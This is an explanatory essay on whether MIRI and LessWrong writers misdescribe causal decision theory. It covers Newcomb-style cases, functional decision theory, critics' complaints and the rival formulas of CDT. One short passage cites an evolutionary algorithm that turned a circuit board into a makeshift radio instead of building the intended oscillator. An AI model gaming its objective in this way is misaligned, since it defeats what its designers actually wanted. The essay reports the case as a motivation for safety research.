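# Do AI-Safety Writers Misrepresent Causal Decision Theory?

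## What is causal decision theory, and why do AI-safety writers reject it?

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. According to causal decision theory (CDT), one of its two main schools, a rational agent picks the act with the best expected effects. According to the other, evidential decision theory (EDT), she picks the act whose performance would lead her to expect the best outcome, whether or not the act helps cause that outcome.

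Since about 2008, a group of writers concerned about AI safety has argued that both theories are defective. Most of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, or wrote on the web forum LessWrong. Their best-known replacement is functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017. Several academic philosophers have replied that these writers attack a version of CDT that its defenders do not hold. Much of the dispute is about four short thought experiments.

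### Effects and signs

According to CDT, EDT and FDT, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The theories differ in which probabilities they use.

The probabilities used to evaluate an act have to vary with the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. His reasoning ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. An evidential decision theorist corrects it by using the conditional probability of passing given that he studies. A causal decision theorist objects that conditional probabilities can also reflect evidence where there is no causal influence. If a coin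 of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads, but the first toss does not affect the second. She therefore counts only the difference that the act itself would make, an idea that philosophers have formalised in several competing ways. For exams and most ordinary choices, both theories recommend the same act, because the act that is evidence of a good outcome also helps cause it.

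### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard case in which the theories imply different choices. He called it Newcomb's problem, after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. The figures here come from Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), *Functional Decision Theory*, which uses dollars to represent how much the agent values each outcome. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99 per cent accuracy has already forecast her choice, and put the million in B only if it forecast that she would take B alone. The predictor has since left.

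An agent who follows EDT treats her choice as evidence about the forecast. She should be 99 per cent sure that B is full if she takes one box, and 99 per cent sure that it is empty if she takes two.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the one-box figure when they discuss EDT, but that is a slip. They get $990,000 from the same sum a few pages later.)

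An agent who follows CDT reasons that the million is either already in box B or not, and that her choice can't change this. Her credence that B is full, q, is therefore the same in both rows.

- One box: $1,000,000q
- Two boxes: $1,001,000q + $1,000(1 − q) = $1,000,000q + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever q is. The predictor's accuracy never enters the comparison, which is what one-boxers find maddening about it.

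Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* contains a good argument for the causal answer, which is to take both boxes. A friend who has seen inside box B and wants you to do well would tell you to take both, whether box B is empty or full. You know her advice without asking, so you may as well follow it. One-boxers reply that nearly all previous players who took one box went home with a million. Whether that record counts against CDT is disputed, and causal decision theorists have a reply.

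Philosophers have reached no consensus on Newcomb's problem after more than fifty years. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 show 39 per cent of 1,071 philosophers leaning towards two boxes and 31 per cent towards one. The gap is much wider among specialists. The forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73 per cent of the 48 decision theorists who answered favoured two boxes and 21 per cent favoured one.

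### Smoking, and a letter about termites

The philosopher Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion case is the usual reason for doubting that EDT is the better guide to getting rich, though Newcomb's problem alone might suggest that it is. In this imaginary case, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99 per cent of the time, gives them a fatal cancer; people without the lesion get the cancer 1 per cent of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000, and she cannot tell whether she has the lesion.

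Under CDT she should smoke, since smoking adds $1,000 and doesn't change her chance of cancer. Under EDT, on a straightforward reading, she should abstain, because smoking is strong evidence that she has the lesion. If smoking is as closely correlated with the lesion as the prediction is with the choice in Newcomb's problem, the expected values are the same as in that problem: $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking. Many philosophers find EDT's advice absurd, because she would give up a pleasure to avoid a symptom without lowering her chance of cancer. David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, called this sort of thing "managing the news".

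Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence". The lesion works by producing a craving (the tickle), which a real agent would notice. Once she has taken the craving into account, she learns nothing more about her arteries by lighting the cigarette, so EDT permits her to smoke. The same argument can be used to defend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so a two-boxer in the survey need not be a causal decision theorist.

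Yudkowsky and Soares agree with causal decision theorists that EDT is wrong, but they call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers drop it. Their own case against EDT is a blackmail letter. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She then gets a letter from a predictor known for honesty, who says she has investigated and sent the letter only because exactly one of two things is true. Either there are no termites and the agent will pay her $1,000, or there are termites and the agent will refuse. Given the letter, paying is evidence that there are no termites, and refusing is evidence that there are. So an agent who follows EDT pays, however well she knows her own mind, even though paying has no effect on the termites. Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse. This explains why MIRI did not simply adopt EDT when it gave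 up on CDT.

### Twins and calculators

The appeal of FDT is clearest in a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. Each twin must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000; if both defect, each receives $1,000; if only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. The twins are in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but they know they reason in the same way from the same considerations.

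Lewis observed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem again, with the twin's choice in place of the box. An agent who follows CDT holds fixed her credence that her twin will cooperate. Whatever that credence is, defecting pays $1,000 more, so she defects, and so does her twin. An agent who follows EDT cooperates, because her cooperation would be excellent evidence that her twin will cooperate too.

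An FDT agent also cooperates, but for a different reason, which Yudkowsky and Soares explain with pocket calculators. If two working calculators of different design, on opposite sides of the globe, each compute 6288 + 1048 and one shows 7336, you can be almost sure that the other does too. Neither display influences the other, but both depend on the sum. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence", which holds when two systems compute the same function and the behaviour of both therefore depends on that function. It differs from coincidence because if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink.

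Under FDT, the agent treats her deliberation as computing a function that takes in her beliefs and goals and returns an act. She then asks which output of that function would have the best results, counting anything that depends on the output, wherever it happens. If the function returns "cooperate", both twins cooperate and she gets $1,000,000, whereas if it returns "defect", she gets $1,000. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's accurate model of her is something like a twin, so the totals are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, as they were for EDT. The lesion does not compute anything and stays the same whatever her function returns, so she smokes.

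The formal difference between CDT and FDT is small. In the version of CDT that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the agent has a diagram of what causes what. She evaluates an act by performing an "intervention", in which she sets the act directly and changes only what lies causally downstream of it. An agent who follows FDT intervenes instead on a node that stands for the output of her decision function. This doesn't involve a signal travelling back in time, and she doesn't believe that it does.

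If the function in fact returns "cooperate", it does so as a matter of logic, so asking what would happen if it returned "defect" is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 had a different sum. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to reason about such impossibilities, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They also have no general method for working out which things in the world depend on a given function, and their equations take that information as given.

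### When both boxes are transparent

So far FDT has recommended the same choice as whichever of its rivals earns more. It disagrees with both in a variant of Newcomb's problem due to Gary Drescher. In this variant, box B is also transparent, and the predictor fills it only if she expects that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, will take B alone. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

Under CDT, she takes both boxes because that gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. She also takes both under EDT, because she can already see the million and her choice gives her no further evidence about whether it is there. Under FDT, she takes only the $1,000,000.

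She evaluates her rule for what to do on seeing two full boxes, without first ruling out the possibilities in which B is empty. The predictor had to consider that rule before packing the boxes. Suppose she would take both boxes if she found B empty. Then a rule of one-boxing on seeing the million is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, and a rule of two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The idea of choosing a whole policy using the beliefs one had before looking comes from updateless decision theory (UDT), which the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

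Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this looks odd. They compare it with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver who can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy will rescue her only if she is really going to pay $1,000 once they reach the city. Many people think she should pay when she gets there, including some who would take both transparent boxes, even though the two problems have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions in this area depend too much on how a problem is described to settle much.

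| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain, unless the tickle defence works | smoke |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Transparent boxes, both full | both boxes | both boxes | one box |

### Why people who think about machines took this up

Academic philosophers developed CDT. Robert Stalnaker sketched the idea in a letter to Lewis in 1972, Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a full theory in 1978, and Skyrms, Lewis and James Joyce produced later versions. Academics have never all agreed about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Terence Horgan, Paul Horwich, and Caspar Hare with Brian Hedden among those who defend one-boxing.

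The critics came from a different background, around MIRI and the website LessWrong. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up AI development. He soon came to fear that development, and the institute turned to theoretical work on how to make very capable AI safe. (Since 2023 it has prioritized policy and public communication.) *A Brief History of LessWrong* traces the site to a group blog on human bias that Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others started in 2006. Yudkowsky moved to the new site in 2009. Much of the early work on alternatives to CDT, including Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), developed through discussion there. Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* shows how differently these writers approached the subject. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its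 own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and observations, and to choose what string to output.

MIRI explains its interest in decision theory most fully in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015). Soares and Fallenstein want a procedure that takes a description of a world and an agent in it and identifies the best act open to that agent, though no computer could run it. They think a person who cannot state what the best decision is, even in theory, is not ready to build a machine that approximates it. They also don't trust testing to make up for that gap. They cite an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce an oscillating circuit instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up oscillations from nearby computers.

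Soares and Fallenstein argue that CDT fails as such a standard, partly because it is underspecified. It treats the agent's act as a single thing one can intervene on, but a machine's act arises from many transistors, perhaps spread over several computers, and it isn't obvious where to intervene. Their larger complaint is that the far-fetched parts of Newcomb's problem are ordinary facts about software. Engineers can copy a program exactly, so a program can meet its twin. Anyone who has the source code can try to predict what the program will do, and the prediction need not be perfect to matter. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its move with 90 per cent accuracy. A program may also be able to rewrite itself. If an agent that follows CDT learns that it is about to be copied and set against the copy, it does better by its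 own standards if it first replaces its decision rule with one that cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein take this as a sign that something is wrong with CDT.

Programs that read one another became a research topic of their own. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) built agents that inspect each other's source code before a single round of the game. The agents can cooperate even when their code differs, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld discusses programs that simulate each other before they move.

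*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a more recent experiment on a language model, Kimi K2.6. The experimenters trained the model on twin prisoner's dilemmas using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards some behaviour over other behaviour. Afterwards it spoke more favourably of CDT. They call this an initial demonstration and want to see how large the effect is in more realistic settings. They care because the decision-theoretic leanings of much more powerful models may matter a great deal to how the future goes.

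## What have philosophers complained of, and in which texts?

The charge that AI-safety writers misdescribe CDT concerns five texts that Yudkowsky and his colleagues wrote over roughly ten years for quite different readers. The oldest is *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a January 2008 post that Yudkowsky wrote for the general readers of the group blog from which LessWrong grew. In 2010 MIRI released his long manuscript *Timeless Decision Theory*, which has the form of an academic paper. Yudkowsky argues there that an agent can consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion case. Gibbard and Harper had argued in 1978 that no rational agent could do both.

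Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) is a technical report for people interested in building safe AI. In the mid-2010s Yudkowsky wrote an introduction to "logical decision theory", his umbrella term for TDT, UDT and their relatives. It appeared on Arbital, a website for technical explanations, in versions for several professions, including one for analytic philosophers.

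The last text is the FDT paper, which Yudkowsky and Soares posted as a preprint in October 2017 and revised in May 2018. They also submitted a version to a philosophy journal, so it seems fair to hold the paper to academic standards that wouldn't suit a blog post.

Nearly all of the documented complaints are about this paper. Three of the four critiques described below quote no other MIRI text to support their complaints, and the fourth is a broader attack on Yudkowsky. Whether the charge also applies to the other four texts has to be judged by reading them.

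### The critics and their standing

Wolfgang Schwarz is the best placed of the critics. He works in decision theory, wrote the textbook that has the example of a friend who has seen inside box B, and refereed the FDT paper for a journal he doesn't name. At the end of 2018 he published a lightly edited part of his report on his blog as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He said he doesn't normally publish his reports, but made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why philosophers had been slow to take up their theory.

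The paper he reported on had already been revised once. He recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected it, which he thought understandable. In his view, a publishable paper makes a significant point, is clearly written, is correctly placed in the literature, and supports its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first standard. He also thought FDT was wrong, but he did not count that against publication, since he is rarely convinced by published papers.

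Schwarz denies that the journal rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders. Highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5 per cent of submissions, and he thinks a few more rounds of major revision could probably have got the paper published somewhere. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a related paper by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, later appeared in one of these highly ranked journals, the *Journal of Philosophy*, in 2020.

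The second critic is William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher best known as a founder of the effective altruism movement. He wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) after the researcher Carl Shulman suggested a quick way of getting at the disagreement between the LessWrong community and academics. MacAskill counts himself among the academic decision theorists, "though I'm not much of a decision theorist", and apologises that the note is sloppier than a philosophy paper. He focuses on the FDT paper to give the discussion a clear object.

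Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, has written two long attacks. In the first, *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023), Adelstein, a former admirer, accuses Yudkowsky of misunderstanding the philosophical positions he dismisses. His first example comes from the philosophy of mind. Some philosophers argue that because we can conceive of a "zombie", a being physically identical to a person but without consciousness, consciousness must be something over and above the physical. Yudkowsky replied by attacking the view that consciousness has no effects, and he assured readers that this was not a straw man. But the argument doesn't require that view. David Chalmers, the argument's best-known defender, commented under Yudkowsky's post that he accepted the possibility of zombies and did not endorse that view.

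That misreading is well documented, and it resembles the alleged misreading of CDT. In both, the critic refutes a version of a position that its defenders need not hold. But it is weak evidence that CDT has been misrepresented, because someone can misread Chalmers and still describe Lewis correctly.

Adelstein's second post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, appeared in June 2026. He is not sure that he is senior enough to count as a philosopher, and he refers readers to MacAskill and Schwarz as better decision theorists. He says that many analytic philosophers are sympathetic to the LessWrong community, and that virtually all of them complain that its members often make philosophical errors, above all in decision theory. This complaint is much broader than saying that they misdescribe CDT, because it would also cover a writer who described CDT perfectly and then rejected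 it for a bad reason.

Adelstein adds, without survey data, that the number of academic decision theorists who accept FDT is "literally zero". An earlier version of the post allowed for one, Levinstein, but he changed it after learning that Levinstein does not accept FDT either. Both of Adelstein's posts have negative scores on LessWrong, where one reader objected, also without survey data, that many accomplished philosophers now do some of their work at AI companies and independent research organisations, and that a significant number of them accept some form of FDT.

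### What they say against FDT

These critics mostly attack FDT. Their objections to it could all be right even if Yudkowsky and Soares said nothing false or unfair about CDT. It is easy to confuse these objections with complaints about how the two describe CDT, because both appear in the same posts and often in the same paragraph.

The best-known objection is MacAskill's Bomb case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected the agent to take the right one. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying she had predicted "right". The agent can see the bomb, and she is the last person in the universe, so no one will learn from her example. According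 to MacAskill, under FDT she should take the left box, since an agent whose algorithm returns "left" will almost never find a bomb there and will save $100. He thinks that on any sane theory, an agent who is certain of the results of each act should choose the act with the best result.

Abram Demski, a decision theorist then at MIRI, replied in the comments. A policy of going left does have the higher expected utility under the probabilities that define the case, and Demski thinks that is the right standard. He argues that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a well-specified way for agents to get into it, and should then judge those agents by how they do across everything that might have happened. That standard is no use to MacAskill's agent, because she is already looking at the bomb. I doubt that either side could persuade the other with this example.

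MacAskill also argues that FDT will often fail to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, even though recommending it was supposed to be FDT's selling point. In his example, Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor bases her predictions on nationality. She can beat chance without running anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT would seem to treat the correlation as merely statistical and recommend taking both boxes.

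He also doesn't think there is a fact about when two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It may be computing the negative of each answer, or it may be computing the same answers as ours in a country where the minus sign marks positive numbers. On his view, nothing in the calculator's physical workings determines which it is doing, so nothing determines whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm either.

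Schwarz describes a case in which following FDT makes an agent's life worse. The agent is deciding whether to have a child, which she knows would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she would quite likely not exist, and she would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that she have the child. An agent who follows CDT doesn't have the child and has a much better life. One commenter objected that the case fails if every ancestor faced the same choice, because the first of them would have had no such reason to reproduce. Schwarz replied that he intended the correlation between father and child to be imperfect, so nothing in the case is impossible.

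Adelstein's 2026 post covers much of the same material and concludes that FDT has no real content, because nobody can say how other algorithms would differ if one's own returned something else. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this gap. Whether it defeats FDT is a serious question, but it is separate from whether they represented causal decision theory fairly.

### Four complaints about the treatment of CDT

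Schwarz's report contains six numbered complaints. Only the last is mainly about the paper's criticism of rival theories, and he calls that criticism "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". Part of that complaint is about EDT. For instance, he objects to the claim that, according to EDT, an agent who is certain she will perform some act must perform it. Together, his report and the other critiques make four separate complaints about CDT.

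One of Schwarz's complaints is that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper contains a false statement. They write that causal decision theorists ask us to imagine the agent's act changing while her decision function stays the same, which would be logically impossible. Schwarz disputes that causal decision theorists ask this, writing "Who says that?"

He also complains that they ignore nearly all of the detailed formulations of CDT and work with one he considers sketchy, Judea Pearl's theory of causal graphs. Even if everything they say about Pearl's version is true, a reader could still come away with a poor idea of what Lewis, Skyrms or Joyce believed.

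Schwarz also points to the replies that causal decision theorists have given to the standard counterexamples. One counterexample is Arif Ahmed's Dicing with Death, in which CDT supposedly goes wrong when an agent tries to escape a Death who can predict her. Schwarz says most causal decision theorists would deny that CDT goes wrong here, and he has published his own answer. He knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a verdict he would call problematic. He also thinks the paper gives the impression that the standard theories rest only on intuitions about cases, when philosophers have supported them with general arguments as well. The most famous are representation theorems, which derive the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler constraints on rational preference. Yudkowsky and Soares cite one of these, Joyce's, but use it to support FDT, and Schwarz doubts that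 it can be adapted in this way.

MacAskill makes the remaining complaint. He understands CDT as a criterion of rightness, a standard for which acts are rational regardless of how the agent chose them. But when Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT does better, they mostly seem to be asking which decision procedure would produce the most utility over the life of an agent who ran it. If so, MacAskill writes, FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT, and it is odd to compare the two as rivals. Adelstein likewise holds that a theory of how to program an AI is not a theory of rational choice.

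Some people on the other side have moved towards this last point. A sympathetic LessWrong post of July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, proposes that the hard cases depend on something outside decision theory, roughly, cooperating with one's past self. Its author expects the recommendations to look much less absurd when presented this way.

| Complaint | Schwarz | MacAskill | Adelstein (2026) |
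|---|---|---|---|
| A false statement about CDT | yes | no | quotes Schwarz and adds an argument |
| Better versions of CDT left out | yes | no | quotes Schwarz |
| Defenders' replies left out | yes | in passing | yes |
| FDT answers a different question | in passing | yes | yes |

The first two complaints therefore come from one person, Schwarz. MacAskill criticizes FDT harshly but never says that its proponents misstate CDT. Adelstein repeats Schwarz's paragraph almost whole, though he adds a reason for thinking it correct. Schwarz may still be right, and he is the specialist of the three, but the number of critics is a poor guide to the strength of the charge.

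Some complaints also depend more on the audience than others. A false statement about CDT is a fault in any text. Leaving out Joyce's latest refinement is a minor fault in a blog post for people who have never heard of Newcomb's problem, but it is harder to excuse in an introduction for analytic philosophers or a submission to their journals.

### Missing predecessors

Schwarz also complains in his report that FDT closely resembles two earlier proposals that the paper doesn't mention, one in David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) and the other Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory". Cases like blackmail and the twin prisoner's dilemma motivated both. This complaint isn't about CDT, and the public record is nearly enough to settle it.

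FDT does resemble Gauthier's theory. He held that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other. An agent may then be rational in keeping a promise even when doing so leaves her worse off, because she benefits from being disposed to keep promises. FDT evaluates the output of a mathematical function and Gauthier evaluates a disposition, but both theories justify such acts by considering more than the act's own effects.

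In the May 2018 preprint, Yudkowsky and Soares write that many people have explored similar ideas, and they name Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham, Gary Drescher, Wei Dai and Gauthier, along with Yudkowsky's own earlier work. Spohn's paper has the subtitle "Why Causal Decision Theorists Should One-Box", so they were hardly hiding that others had made similar arguments. But the only work by Gauthier they cite is a 1994 article, "Assure and Threaten". They do not cite *Morals by Agreement* or Fisher.

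Schwarz may have been reading a different text. He quotes two passages from the manuscript that can be checked against this preprint. The sentence about the agent's act changing while her decision function stays fixed appears there almost word for word, but the other passage does not. In the manuscript he refereed, the authors wrote that FDT never does worse than CDT or EDT when a dilemma is fair, and often does better. In the preprint they write only that it "does appear to be superior" in such cases. So the refereed text was not the version of May 2018, and it may not have been the version of October 2017 either. It could have had a different bibliography, so the preprint can't show that Schwarz was wrong about what he read.

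Schwarz's complaint also applies to the preprint, though less strongly. He had asked the authors to explain how FDT relates to the earlier proposals, and a list of names in one sentence does not do that. They come closest when they consider a variant of FDT in which the agent asks how she would fare with a different decision function, then imitates the best one. This is close to Gauthier's test. They reject the variant because the predictor in Newcomb's problem is predicting the function the agent actually has. To get the right answer, the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the substitute, which brings back the impossible supposition that the variant was meant to avoid. This is a reasonable start on the comparison Schwarz wanted, but they do not connect it with Gauthier or anyone else. They also call FDT "an entirely new decision theory",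 which fits poorly with their list of earlier proposals.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, has more or less conceded the point. He wrote in a forum discussion that the paper does a poor job of placing itself in context because its authors were AI researchers who knew the philosophical literature less well. He added that MIRI was not very good at talking to philosophers and had too many other priorities to put in the effort he would have liked. He then supplied some of that context, placing MIRI's work in a tradition that the philosopher Preston Greene calls "success-first" decision theory. Greene counts *Morals by Agreement* as part of that tradition.

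## Which version of causal decision theory do these texts attack?

Schwarz's charge that Yudkowsky and Soares ignore almost all of the detailed formulations of CDT is too strong as a description of the May 2018 preprint. They write out an equation under the name of CDT only for Pearl's version, which uses causal graphs. But they also cite Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce. They borrow a formula from Gibbard and Harper, rely on a theorem of Joyce's, and discuss a procedure that Joyce added to CDT in 2012.

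However, the paper does not explain how Lewis, Skyrms or Joyce calculate the expected utility of an act. This omission would be serious if their calculations gave different answers from Pearl's in the cases the paper discusses.

### The formulas

Causal decision theorists disagree about how often there is a definite fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. J. Dmitri Gallow shows in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that this disagreement accounts for most of the differences between their formulas.

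The oldest formula is the one that Gibbard and Harper published in 1978, following Stalnaker:

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

Here A is an act open to the agent, O is a possible outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. V(O) is how much she values O. P is her credence, or degree of belief, from 0 to 1. A □→ O means "if she did A, O would result", and P(A □→ O) is her credence in that claim. Evidential decision theory instead uses P(O | A), the agent's credence in O given that she does A.

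The formula goes wrong if there is sometimes no fact about what would have happened. Suppose someone offers you a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You might think that if you turn the bet down, there is no fact about whether you would have won it. In Gallow's version of the example, you then have zero credence that you would lose $99 and zero credence that you would lose $100. The formula therefore values the bet at zero and permits you to take it.

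Lewis denied that there are always such facts. In 1981 he proposed:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(AK)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a complete claim about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present act. P(K) is her credence in K, and V(AK) is the value she expects from doing A if K is true. Lewis wrote his hypotheses as lists of claims about chances. For the coin, the relevant claim is that if you took the bet, you would have a 50% chance of losing $99 and a 50% chance of losing $100. The bet's value under the formula is then −$99.50.

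Skyrms used the same formula but described the Ks differently. In Newcomb's problem, one of Lewis's Ks would be "if the agent took one box she would get $1,000,000, and if she took both she would get $1,001,000". Skyrms found "if" sentences of this kind ambiguous, so he did not want to treat them as basic. For him, a K is a full description of the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence when she decides. His corresponding K would include the fact that box B is full.

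Joyce doubted that there are always facts even about the chances. Suppose you had one more child than you ever will. Joyce thought there was no fact about what her chance of becoming a dentist would be. In 1999 he used a method called imaging, as Sobel had before him. It starts from possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. As Gallow explains in *Decision and foreknowledge*, an imaging function takes a world and returns a probability distribution over the worlds that might result if the agent did A there. She does A in all of the resulting worlds.

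Writing Wᴬ for the distribution that the function returns for a world W, the agent's credence in any claim C, imaged on A, is

Pᴬ(C) = Σ P(W) × Wᴬ(C)

and the expected utility of A is

U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(W) × V(W)

Both sums run over all worlds. In effect, she moves her credence in each world to wherever A would have led from there.

Sobel also proposed a stricter reading of "if", which Schwarz criticises in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*. On this reading, "if A were true, B would be true" holds only if B is already true and would remain so, or if A would cause B. Schwarz argues that the restriction is either pointless or harmful. If it never excludes anything, Sobel's theory is the same as Gibbard and Harper's. If it excludes some results, the agent's credences in the possible results of A add up to less than 1, so the formula gives the wrong value for A.

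On the harshest reading of Sobel, an agent multiplies the value of each act by her probability of doing it. Suppose she can take either 50 cents or a dollar, and is 90 per cent sure that she will take the 50 cents. She would then value the 50 cents at 0.9 × $0.50 = $0.45 and the dollar at 0.1 × $1 = $0.10, and so take the 50 cents. Schwarz concludes that Sobel can't have meant this.

The philosophers Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed the "interventionist" version in 1994, and Pearl and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock later endorsed it:

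U(A) = Σ P(O | do(A)) × V(O)

This is the evidential formula with do(A) in place of A, where do(A) is an intervention that sets the act directly. Meek and Glymour suggested that causal and evidential decision theorists could agree on how to calculate expected utility and disagree only on whether to treat acts as interventions. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the rule says to choose the act a that maximizes E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x), where E is the expected value, V is the utility of the outcome, ACT is the variable for the agent's act, and OBS is the variable for what she has observed, here x.

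None of these formulas quite matches the slogan Yudkowsky and Soares use to introduce CDT, in which the agent asks which of her physical acts "causes the best outcome". Gallow discusses a case by Brian Hedden that shows the difference. You want a window broken, and someone else's rock is about to break it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock theirs aside and break the window, but you will have wasted some effort. Your throw would cause the result you want, yet every existing version of CDT advises against it, because the window will break whatever you do. But Lewis and Skyrms also opened papers with equally loose slogans, and the looseness makes no difference to the dilemmas in the FDT paper.

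### Newcomb's problem in three versions

To compare the formulas, suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem is 10 per cent confident that she will take one box, and believes the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. The third column of the table shows her credences before she supposes anything. Her credence that the million is there is 0.108, the sum of the two rows in which the box is full.

| Choice and contents of B | Value | Credence | Imaged on one box | Imaged on two boxes |
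|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | $1,000,000 | 0.099 | 0.108 | 0 |
| One box, empty | $0 | 0.001 | 0.892 | 0 |
| Two boxes, full | $1,001,000 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.108 |
| Two boxes, empty | $1,000 | 0.891 | 0 | 0.892 |

Gibbard and Harper's formula uses her credence that she would get $1,000,000 if she took one box. She would get it if and only if box B is already full, so this credence is 0.108. Her credence that she would get $1,001,000 if she took both boxes is 0.108 for the same reason.

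- One box: 0.108 × $1,000,000 + 0.892 × $0 = $108,000
- Two boxes: 0.108 × $1,001,000 + 0.892 × $1,000 = $109,000

Under Lewis's formula, she has two dependency hypotheses. The first is true if the box is full, and on it she would get $1,000,000 from one box and $1,001,000 from two. The second is true if the box is empty, and on it she would get nothing from one box and $1,000 from two. Her credences in them are therefore 0.108 and 0.892, so the sums are the same. They are also the same if she describes her hypotheses in Skyrms's way.

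Under Joyce's formula, she moves her credences as shown in the last two columns of the table. When she supposes that she takes one box, the 0.009 from "two boxes, full" moves to "one box, full", because taking one box would not have emptied it. The 0.891 from "two boxes, empty" moves to "one box, empty". Her expected payoffs are again $108,000 for one box and $109,000 for two.

To evaluate one-boxing, an evidential decision theorist would discard the two-box rows and rescale the remaining probabilities in the third column to sum to 1, which would make her 99 per cent sure of the million. Pearl's formula gives a different result. The causal graph has no arrow from the act to the box, so intervening on the act does not change the credence of 0.108 in the million, and two-boxing again comes out ahead by $1,000.

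Gallow explains why the formulas agree. Gibbard and Harper's agrees with Lewis's whenever each act would have a definite outcome and the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about. Joyce's agrees with Lewis's when the imaging function follows the chances and the agent has no special evidence about the future. Newcomb's problem is an easy case for all of them because the million dollars is either in the box or not.

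### Are the graphs only a convenience?

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated the complaint about Pearl. In footnote 8 of the preprint, they say they use graphs because these are simple, formal and easy to visualise, and they acknowledge that some causal decision theorists don't fully endorse the resulting equations. They say they rely only on the independence relations in the graphs. In Newcomb's problem, for example, all that matters is that the agent's act does not causally influence the prediction. They say their conclusions hold for any version of CDT that respects those relations.

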